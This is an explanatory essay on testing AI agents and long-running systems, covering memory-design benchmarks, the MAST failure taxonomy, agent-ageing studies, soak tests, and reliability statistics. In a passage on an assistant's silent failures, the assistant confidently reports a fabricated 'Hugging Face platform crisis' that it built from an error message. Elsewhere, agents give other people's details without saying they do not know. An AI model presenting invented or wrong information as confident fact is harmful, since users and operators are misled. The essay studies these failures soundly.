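Developers replace models often, so they need to know whether the best design for one model will also be the best for the next. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, conclude that the ranking of memory designs stays the same when the model changes. They tested three types of memory with the model gpt-oss-20b. Retrieval memory stores text and looks up passages relevant to a question, accumulation memory puts recent history back into the prompt, and hybrid memory does both. The best hybrid memory scored 44.9 at finding facts in long histories, compared with 33.9 for the best accumulation memory and 33.2 for the best retrieval memory.

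Orogat and colleagues then reran one retrieval memory with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored 33.7, still well below the hybrid memory with the weaker model. This is good evidence that a better model did not make up for the retrieval memory's weakness at finding facts. But they ran no other memory design with the stronger model, so the result does not establish how the designs rank with it.

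The result also differed between tests. On the test of learning new material within a session, the retrieval memory scored 11.4 with the weaker model and 26.2 with the stronger one. The second score is higher than the 20.7 that the best accumulation memory scored with the weaker model, although Orogat and colleagues state that accumulation stayed ahead. The retrieval memory's average over four tests rose from 23.8 to 30.8, which is higher than any design's average with the weaker model.

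*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) contains a better test of whether rankings hold when the model or the difficulty of the tasks changes. It compares LangMem, a more complex memory system, with a minimal retrieval memory called BRIDGE. On standard benchmarks, the minimal memory did as well as complex ones. On four tests designed to distinguish the two systems, LangMem was better at applying rules and BRIDGE at finding patterns. When two other models answered the questions from the same retrieved text, the original winner of each test won again in all eight comparisons. On harder versions of the tests, however, LangMem's lead disappeared and BRIDGE's narrowed.

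A stronger model can also fail to make up for much of a memory system's weakness. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 143 questions about building projects, where the agent had to combine facts from earlier conversations with a digital model of the building. The best system answered 32.4% correctly, and accuracy stayed below 60% even when a stronger model answered the questions. The systems often retrieved text on the right topic but had stored the facts incompletely or in fragments.

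The effect of a planning format, by contrast, depends heavily on the model. Orogat and colleagues tested ten models with CrewAI, a framework that can ask a model to write a plan in a strict format before it answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 13.0% without a plan to 3.4% with one, and 84.7% of its outputs broke the format. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, never broke the format, and their accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who tested the design only with Qwen-7B would have expected a serious problem that the newest models did not have.

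Orogat and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy but only partly explained it. They attribute it to formatting failures rather than poor reasoning, which fits Qwen-7B but not GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 never broke the format, yet its accuracy still fell from 86% to 60% on a harder set of mathematics problems.

### Learning from failures

When a system fails, the records of its runs can help developers decide what to change. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 150 traces, or full records of runs, from five multi-agent systems. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on the traces, without a prepared list of faults. They identified 14 failure modes and sorted them into three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Three annotators refined the definitions by independently labelling 15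 of the traces, in batches of five, and discussing their disagreements. In the final rounds their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The resulting list is called MAST. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to apply it to 1,642 traces from seven systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The most common failures were repeating steps (15.7% of failures recorded), taking actions that did not match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), and not recognising that the task was complete (12.4%).

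Some of these failures would be hard to see in a diagram. ChatDev, one of the systems, imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Its diagram correctly showed a review stage, but not how little the reviewers checked. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but still contained bugs because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

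Agreement among annotators shows that they recognise the same faults, but not that those faults caused the failures. Testing the cause requires fixing a fault and measuring the result. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, keeping the same model. Clarifying the roles so that the chief executive agent had the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and checking the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These gains are evidence that the design matters, though many tasks still failed. They do not show that a team works better than a single agent on the same tasks, because MAST covers only multi-agent systems.

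### How researchers test new agent designs

Such comparisons are rare in the papers that propose new agents. *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering* (Li and Storhaug, 2026) reviewed 18 studies from leading software engineering conferences. Only one used an existing agentic system as a baseline. Six compared their agent with classical methods such as program analysis, and six with a language model that had only a simple prompt or some extra training. Li and Storhaug chose the studies by title and availability and do not claim that the sample is representative.

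Thirteen of the 18 ran ablations. These can show that a component contributes to its own system, but not that the whole system is better than a rival. For example, if removing a planner makes an agent worse, the rest of the agent may depend on the planner, and an agent designed without one might do better than both versions.

*VReAct* reports more clearly than most papers how much of its design remains untested. The full design checks an agent's work at three levels: individual steps, how the steps fit together, and the final answer. The pilot study left out the second level. It compared five versions of an agent on five questions that each required four linked facts. The plain agent answered none of them. A version with checks and no planner was right in eight of ten runs, but the second run of each question repeated the first, so this amounts to four of the five questions.

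Adding a planner to the version with checks reduced its score to one correct run out of ten. (If the two runs of each question were identical, the number of correct runs could not be odd, so at least one of these reported details must be wrong.) In one run the agent correctly found a man's birthplace, then followed a badly formed plan to the wrong explorer. Every step passed its check because each answer was of the right type and appeared in the retrieved text. *VReAct* argues that the missing middle level would have caught the error. That may be true, but the pilot cannot test it, and the score is evidence against adding a planner to the system as built.

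The pilot also cannot establish that the checks caused the improvement over the plain agent, because the versions with checks also had a guard that stopped the agent from repeating the same action. The plain agent often failed by repeating itself, so the guard alone might account for much of the difference. *VReAct* acknowledges this and lists separating the effects of the guard and the checks as its first planned experiment.

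## How soak testing finds faults that appear only with time

Most benchmark runs start a system afresh and stop it when the task ends, so they cannot reveal a fault that takes days to develop. Engineers run soak tests to find such faults, mainly software ageing, which is the gradual decline of a program's performance or dependability while it runs. A program may hold on to memory it no longer needs (a memory leak), leave temporary files behind, or let a small rounding error grow.

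### The Patriot missile clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the nearby air base but never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, traces the failure to a clock error that had grown for more than 100 hours.

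The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, so the computer had to cut it short. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small. After t seconds, the calculated time was therefore t × 2⁻²⁰ seconds behind.

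To follow a missile, the Patriot predicted where it would be next and searched only a window around that point. The clock error moved the window away from the missile:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the window had shifted by 50%, and the system could no longer track a Scud.

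The battery would have passed a one-hour test, and also an eight-hour test that checked only whether it still followed its targets. But detailed data recorded by Israeli crews showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. The drift was proportional to time, so the 20-hour limit could be calculated from the rate of 2.5% an hour. US Army officials received the data two weeks before the attack but never calculated the limit, because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They corrected the software and warned crews about "very long run times", without saying how long. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have kept the error small by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

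Skeel explains why such a tiny error mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, the difference between them is almost exactly right. When engineers adapted the software to fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. A soak test result applies only to the version that ran, so a long test of the earlier software would not have revealed this fault. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

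The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but a battery with a correct clock might still have missed the Scud. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

### Setting up a soak test

Testers first have to choose a load. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, tested the server programs that run language models. They raised the rate of requests until a server's output stopped growing, then ran the test at 85% of that rate. They sent requests at random intervals, without waiting for the server to finish earlier ones. If they had waited for each answer, they would have sent fewer requests whenever the server slowed down, which would have made the slowdown look smaller.

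It is hard to choose how long a soak test should run, because nobody knows in advance when a fault will appear. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, ran four AI-written web applications for 50 hours each. In one, a process monitor, response times fell during the first 20 hours, then rose steadily from about hour 25 until the end. A 24-hour test would have suggested that the application was getting faster.

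Testers sometimes save time by sending the same number of requests in half the hours. This works for faults that depend on the number of requests, but not for faults that depend on elapsed time. The Patriot's clock error, for example, grew with running time, so giving the system twice as many missiles to track per hour would not have made the error grow faster.

Soak tests need to measure the system's internal state, such as its memory use, as well as what users experience. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, had AI tools write four applications, each in three programming languages. All 12 versions passed functional tests before running for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in 11 of them. In four of those, response times and throughput did not get worse, so a tester who measured only these would have missed the rise in memory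 use.

The growth is limited evidence that the programs were faulty, because Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues measured the memory of the whole server, including the operating system. Memory also grew in three human-written Python applications for similar tasks, and it grew faster there than in the AI-written Python versions.

### Telling a trend from noise

Memory use goes up and down all the time, so testers need a way to decide whether it is really growing. A common choice is the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every reading with every later one. It counts +1 if the later reading is higher and −1 if it is lower, and adds up the results:

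S = Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), over all pairs with i < j.

Suppose a program's memory use, measured hourly, is 10, 12, 11 and 14 megabytes. The later reading is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so S = 5 − 1 = 4. If the same four readings came in random order, S would be at least 4 one time in six, so this is very weak evidence of growth.

The Theil–Sen method estimates how fast the quantity is growing. It calculates the slope between every pair of readings and takes the median, so one freak reading has little effect on the estimate. Here the six slopes are 2, 0.5, 1.33, −1, 1 and 3 megabytes per hour, and their median is about 1.2.

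Both methods give far too much confidence if testers treat the readings as independent. A server's memory use is almost the same as it was five seconds earlier, so another reading adds little information. Cotroneo and Cukic took 25,920 readings, one every five seconds for 36 hours, and neighbouring readings had a correlation of about 0.99. Their correction for the slope multiplies the variance by (1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 199, so the 25,920 readings are worth only about 130 independent ones. Cotroneo and Cukic note that researchers who study software ageing seldom make such corrections. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues describe no such correction, so their p-values are probably too small.

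Testing many quantities at once also produces false alarms. Cotroneo and Cukic monitored about 34 indicators in six runs, or roughly 200 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten would show a trend by chance. They therefore used a procedure that limits the expected share of false findings among flagged trends to 10%. They also fixed the list of indicators before looking at the data and accepted a trend only if the Mann–Kendall test and the interval around the Theil–Sen slope agreed.

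Testers should look at the graph even when a trend is statistically significant. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues found that response times in one of the AI-written applications rose by a statistically significant 71 milliseconds per hour, but that the result was due in large part to a single spike.

### A 216-hour test of language-model servers

Cotroneo and Cukic compared the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three servers: vLLM, a widely used open-source server program; NVIDIA's Triton server with an older vLLM engine; and a basic server, built with the PyTorch library, that answered one request at a time. Each ran for 36 hours, and three further 36-hour runs with changed conditions brought the total to 216 hours.

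Users would have noticed almost no change, because response times, throughput and the share of dropped requests stayed level in nearly every setup. The basic server was overloaded and dropped 15.6% of requests, but that share did not grow. With vLLM alone, the typical response time rose by about 5 milliseconds per hour, about 2% over the whole run, while throughput improved slightly.

Inside the servers, private memory (memory that a program does not share with others) grew in every deployment. These are the results for the three main ones:

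| Deployment | Growth per hour | 95% interval | Projected growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone | 1.8 KB | 0.7 to 23.8 KB | 1 MB |
| Basic PyTorch server | 31 KB | 21 to 88 KB | 22 MB |
| Triton with older vLLM engine | 157 KB | 33 to 228 KB | 110 MB |

These leaks are real but too small to matter on a modern server, even at 110 megabytes a month, so they give little reason to doubt that one of these systems can run for 30 days. The projection assumes steady growth, however, and 30 days is 20 times as long as the test. That assumption is least safe for Triton with the older engine, where memory use stayed level for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes at a time.

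In further runs, the basic server's memory grew by 103 KB per hour instead of 31 when it handled less than a third as many requests. This suggests that the leak depends on elapsed time, in which case sending requests faster would not have shortened the test. The older engine leaked 13 KB per hour without Triton, and the newer one leaked 5.9 KB with Triton. Adding Triton therefore multiplied the newer engine's leak by about three and the older engine's by twelve. A tester who measured each change separately would have underestimated their combined effect. Cotroneo and Cukic conclude that ageing is a property of the whole deployment, but their comparison also mixes three versions of vLLM, so it can't show exactly which difference is responsible.

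Each configuration ran only once. The intervals in the table reflect variation within that run, so a second run might give a rate outside them. This makes the difference between the basic server and Triton uncertain, especially since the basic server's rate tripled under a lighter load. The difference between vLLM alone and Triton with the older engine is much larger, and their intervals do not overlap. The tests also used one model, one type of graphics chip and steady artificial traffic, and 36 hours may be too short to reveal slower faults. No run crashed, but estimating a failure rate from failure-free hours takes a separate calculation.

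A more basic gap is that the testers logged the timing, status and length of each answer, but not whether it was correct. That may be reasonable for a server running a fixed model, but it is a serious omission for a system that learns about its users.

### Agents that age while the model stays the same

An agent with a memory changes every time someone uses it, even if nobody touches the model. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how this affects its answers. They distinguish four mechanisms of ageing:

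- Compression: the agent loses details when it summarises or rewrites its memory. The measure is the share of facts missing from memory at the end.
- Interference: the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy on facts that the memory still holds.
- Revision: a fact has changed, and the agent gives an outdated version. The measure is the share of changed facts for which this happens.
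- Maintenance: an operation on the system damages its memory. The measure is the extra loss of facts after someone replaces the model that writes the memory, compared with an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with six models in more than 400 runs, each 50 to 200 sessions long. They generated the conversations and planted facts in them. In one example, the user mentions a library membership number in session 1, and an uncle's number comes up in session 14. At regular checkpoints, the agent must give the user's number. The questions do not alter the memory, and a program scores the answers against a key.

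The table shows the losses of four memory systems over 50 sessions with the model gpt-6-luna, where 0 means no loss.

| Memory system | How it stores conversations | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps every exchange and searches them | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | Sorts exchanges into topics and a user profile | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
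| Self-managed | Lets the model edit a notebook | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

None of the ten systems was best on all four measures. Consolidating appears to survive maintenance well because it had already lost nearly all its facts by the end, so a change of model could do little further damage.

An early test would have been misleading, because naive RAG correctly answered 99% of the questions about unchanged facts at session 8 but only 62% at session 50. With the weaker gpt-4o-mini, it ended at 58%. A better model made little difference because the search failed to find the right passages. When the agent could read the whole history instead, accuracy at session 50 was 8% with gpt-4o-mini and 94% with gpt-6-luna.

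Some losses were sudden. One agent kept a running summary and correctly named the user's favourite cosmetics brand at every checkpoint up to session 30. By then the line about the brand had moved towards the end of the summary. When the summary exceeded its word limit, the system cut off the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone. A test that stopped at session 30 would have missed this failure.

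Agents seldom indicated that anything was wrong. As the number of similar entries grew, Naive RAG with gpt-4o-mini increasingly gave another person's details and rarely answered that it did not know. The instructions to give only a name or number may have encouraged this.

### Locating the fault with a perfect retriever

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the memory failed. The agent may have stored the fact badly, failed to find it, or misunderstood it. Zhu and colleagues separate these possibilities by asking the same questions under three conditions:

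1. The agent works as usual, with accuracy A₁.
2. A perfect retriever replaces the agent's own search. It hands over every stored item that contains the right answer or a competing one, without saying which is right. The accuracy is A₂.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations, so neither storage nor search can fail. The accuracy is A₃.

The loss from searching is A₂ − A₁, the loss from storing is A₃ − A₂, and the loss from using the information is 1 − A₃. They add up to the agent's total error, 1 − A₁.

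In one test, the user's budget app worked with a bank called ZephyrBank, while a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems named StarlingBank. Replacing the search step with the perfect retriever corrected the answer for Naive RAG and two other systems, so the fault was in their search. It did not help a system called Mem0, which had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and had stored nothing that linked ZephyrBank to the user's app. Only the original conversation corrected Mem0's answer, so the fault was in how Mem0 writes its memory. The other two systems summarise their memories and have no search step to replace. Their summaries no longer mentioned ZephyrBank.

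Zhu and colleagues say the method points to a likely place for repair but does not prove a unique cause. AgingBench is also an accelerated test with artificial conversations. Its 50-session histories change some facts 24 times, far more often than most users would. It can show how a memory system fails under these conditions, but not how soon it would fail in ordinary use.

### Eight weeks of silent failures

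Evidence from real use is scarcer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which verify that the system follows its operator's written rules. Over eight weeks, Wu still documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. These incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and some had begun before the study.

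In one incident, a malformed character cut short a request to a model, and the server returned an error. A logging fault added the error message to the material stored for the next model, which then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). Nothing crashed, and the assistant sent the analysis to the user on time as part of a routine digest.

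People noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because a fault that a test catches at once never becomes a silent failure. The study therefore cannot show that the tests were useless, only that serious faults remained even though thousands of tests passed.

For months, 67 of the governance checks passed every time because they ran no code. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which passed anyway. Breaking a system on purpose is a good way to find out whether its checks can detect faults.

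Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the governance audits would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audits would block 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring. Wu wrote those checks with the incidents in mind, so the high figure is unsurprising and is little evidence of how well the audits would catch new kinds of fault.

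This evidence comes from one system with one attentive operator, so the 70% could be quite different elsewhere. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and the record leaves out any failure nobody has noticed.

### Still running and still right

Long-running systems often use heartbeats, regular signals that show a component is working. Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, reports on a coding agent whose memory programs leave a record each time they start, so a missing record shows that a program has stopped. In two months the programs started 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks. Helwig repaired faults as they appeared, so the low failure count in later weeks is evidence only about the repaired version. The evidence is also self-reported and comes from a single case.

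A heartbeat signal cannot show that an agent's memory is helping it. Earlier in the same project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three consecutive sessions, even though it had the design documents each time. The Patriot battery at Dhahran was likewise still running after 100 hours, but its calculations were wrong. A soak test can show that a system's answers remain correct only if someone scores them throughout.

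If a retailer's assistant is supposed to run for 30 days without a restart, a 30-day run at the Christmas load, with memory use and response times recorded, would be good evidence that it can. To check whether its answers stay correct, the retailer could create fictional customers with known orders and addresses, change some of those details during the run, and ask about them every few days. The questions should go to a copy of the assistant's memory, because asking about a fact could refresh it in the original. With only 200 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, chance alone can easily move the score by three percentage points, so a real decline of one or two points would be hard to detect.

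Prepared questions reveal only the faults someone has foreseen. Wu therefore sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and reports that this kept finding more faults than the automated checks. The retailer could do the same with a sample of real conversations.

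## How much reliability a failure-free run supports

Operational reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated use. A failure-free run is evidence that a system is reliable, but a single run usually supports only a modest claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p so large that this chance would be below 5%. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper limit:

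p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 conversations without a failure, the exact limit is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%.

The same reasoning applies to running time. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running T hours without one is e^(−λT). After such a run, the 95% upper confidence limit on λ is about 3/T. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, so its lower limit is about T/3.

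The language-model servers never crashed in the 36-hour soak tests, and each run supports a mean time to failure of at least 12 hours. A server that averaged 12 hours between crashes would have practically no chance of lasting 30 days. The tests are not evidence that the servers are this bad, but they are too short to distinguish such a server from one that never crashes. Combining the six runs gives 216 hours and would raise the lower limit to 72 hours, but the runs used different configurations, so the combined figure does not describe any one system.

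A developer who wants to show that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years. Ten copies running at once would take about four months. If one failure occurs, the upper limit rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, and the developer needs more than 47,000 hours in total.

One clean 30-day run of the retailer's assistant supports a mean time to failure of at least 10 days. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant has a 90% chance of lasting 30 days, the retailer would need 29 clean 30-day runs, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

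### The chance of another run as long

The 95% in these limits means that a system that falls short of a limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the tested system meets the limit, which is what most people want to know. Bayesian statistics gives that probability, but the assessor first has to state a prior, which describes what they believed about the failure rate before the test.

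Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, chose a prior meant to represent ignorance. It treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t more is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after a failure-free 30-day run the assistant would have an even chance of completing another. After a failure-free run of only 36 hours, its chance of lasting 30 days would be about 5%.

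Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, because it gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one. They therefore also asked what an assessor would have to believe before a failure-free test of 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that the system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor put that chance at 45.8% before the test. The test raised it only to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the assessor's prior belief.

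### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more dependable than this. The most common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

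Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

Faster testing helps if a system rarely receives inputs and testers can run each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers can do little to speed up its tests.

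Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from one program. The trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers would need the same impossibly long test to find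 out how rarely the versions fail together. Developers who use one language model to check another face a similar problem if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) defended their conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* but denied that they had meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment was sound and could recognise a wrong answer. This is a serious concern for language models, because developers can run thousands of copies at once but often cannot score the answers as easily. If an automatic scorer misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean trials support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

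### Self-driving cars

In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The table gives their results for deaths and for two events that happen more often.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
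|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the death rate by test driving before release.

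By June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. This does not contradict Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo covered much of that distance while carrying passengers. The total also does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of them and Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes that caused death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, though its exact size depends on how well Waymo has matched the human figures to the streets where its cars drive.

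### Adding evidence from the design

One reply to these calculations is that assessors know more than the test result. For example, engineers may have thoroughly verified a simple backup system that can bring a car to a safe stop. Such knowledge is difficult to turn into a prior without inventing details. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a partial statement of belief. Of all the priors compatible with that statement, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

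*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case for a test without failures, the assessor assigns the remaining 10% to the car being barely less safe than a human driver, because an unacceptable car is hardest to detect when it is so close to acceptable.

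The assessor starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and needs 95%, or 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Driving n clean miles multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the car's target rate. The car therefore needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no clean miles, while one who starts with 10% has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

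The method is therefore only as good as the assessor's reasons for the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show how hard it is to justify 90% confidence from a track record. If a development method has succeeded in all of n similar projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. If success means an extremely low failure rate, developers may not know which of the earlier projects succeeded.

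Guidance for aircraft software does not rely on predicted failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the guidance's reason, which is that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini object that good development practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate either. They prefer an explicit probability, even if it shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence.

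### Faults that build up to a limit

The calculations so far assume that a system is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its thousandth. This suits faults that strike at random, for example when a rare combination of inputs occurs. But many of the faults that soak tests look for build up until they reach a limit. For these,

time to failure = spare capacity ÷ growth rate.

Suppose the retailer's assistant starts with 6,000 megabytes of spare memory and leaks 5 megabytes an hour. The memory will run out after 1,200 hours, or 50 days. If a 36-hour run measures the leak accurately, it is good evidence that the memory will last 30 days, even though the rule of three supports a mean of only 12 hours between random faults. But the measurement has to be precise. If the leak could be as fast as 10 megabytes an hour, the memory might last only 25 days.

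Growth in steps is harder to extrapolate. Suppose memory use instead jumps by 300 megabytes at random moments, once every 60 hours on average. The average growth is still 5 megabytes an hour, and the twentieth jump uses up the spare memory after about 50 days. But a 36-hour run has a 55% chance of containing no jump, and from such a run the retailer would conclude that the memory never runs out. It would estimate 30 days from a run with one jump and 15 days from a run with two. The retailer would have to run the test long enough to see many jumps, or find out what causes them.

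The type of fault also determines whether many short runs can replace a long one. For random faults, 720 copies running for an hour each provide as much evidence as one copy running for 720 hours. But short runs can miss faults that build up over time. A hundred Patriot batteries could each have run for an hour without losing a target, although every one would have failed after about 20 hours.

### Assumptions that AI agents strain

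The rule of three assumes independent trials, but failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that difficult inputs tend to arrive together and that one failure may corrupt a program's internal state, making the next more likely. An agent with a memory is especially vulnerable to this corruption, because one false entry in its memory can cause errors in many later conversations.

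When failures cluster, an unreliable system can pass many tests in a row. Suppose the assistant fails on every request when the delivery company's website is down, which happens one day in 20, so its failure rate is 5%. If the retailer sends 10,000 test requests in one day, there is a 95% chance that all of them succeed. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%.

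Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming tests are independent can make assessments "extremely optimistic". They extend conservative Bayesian inference to include doubts about independence. In some cases, the extended method gives less confidence in a system with no observed failures than in one with a few. This can happen because a system whose failures cluster often produces a long run without failures, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that the tests are independent.

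The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. After engineers fix a fault, they cannot simply add the earlier failure-free hours to the later ones, since the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Self-driving cars change while they collect miles, a licensed model may be updated, and an agent's memory changes with every conversation.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes two responses to this problem. Some methods let an assessor use evidence from an earlier version of the software if the assessor can justify believing that the new version is an improvement. In staged deployment, a developer limits the risk at first and expands the deployment as evidence of safe operation builds up.

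Salako and Muhammad study the quality of the records, using the example of a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. If a log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or gave a false alarm, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious. Some failures are also hard to identify. When the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, engineers have to simulate the journey without braking to find out whether the alarm was false.

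Finally, the test inputs have to match the system's operational profile. If 90% of customers ask where their order is, about 90% of the test conversations should be about that. Musa described in 1993 how to draw up operational profiles.

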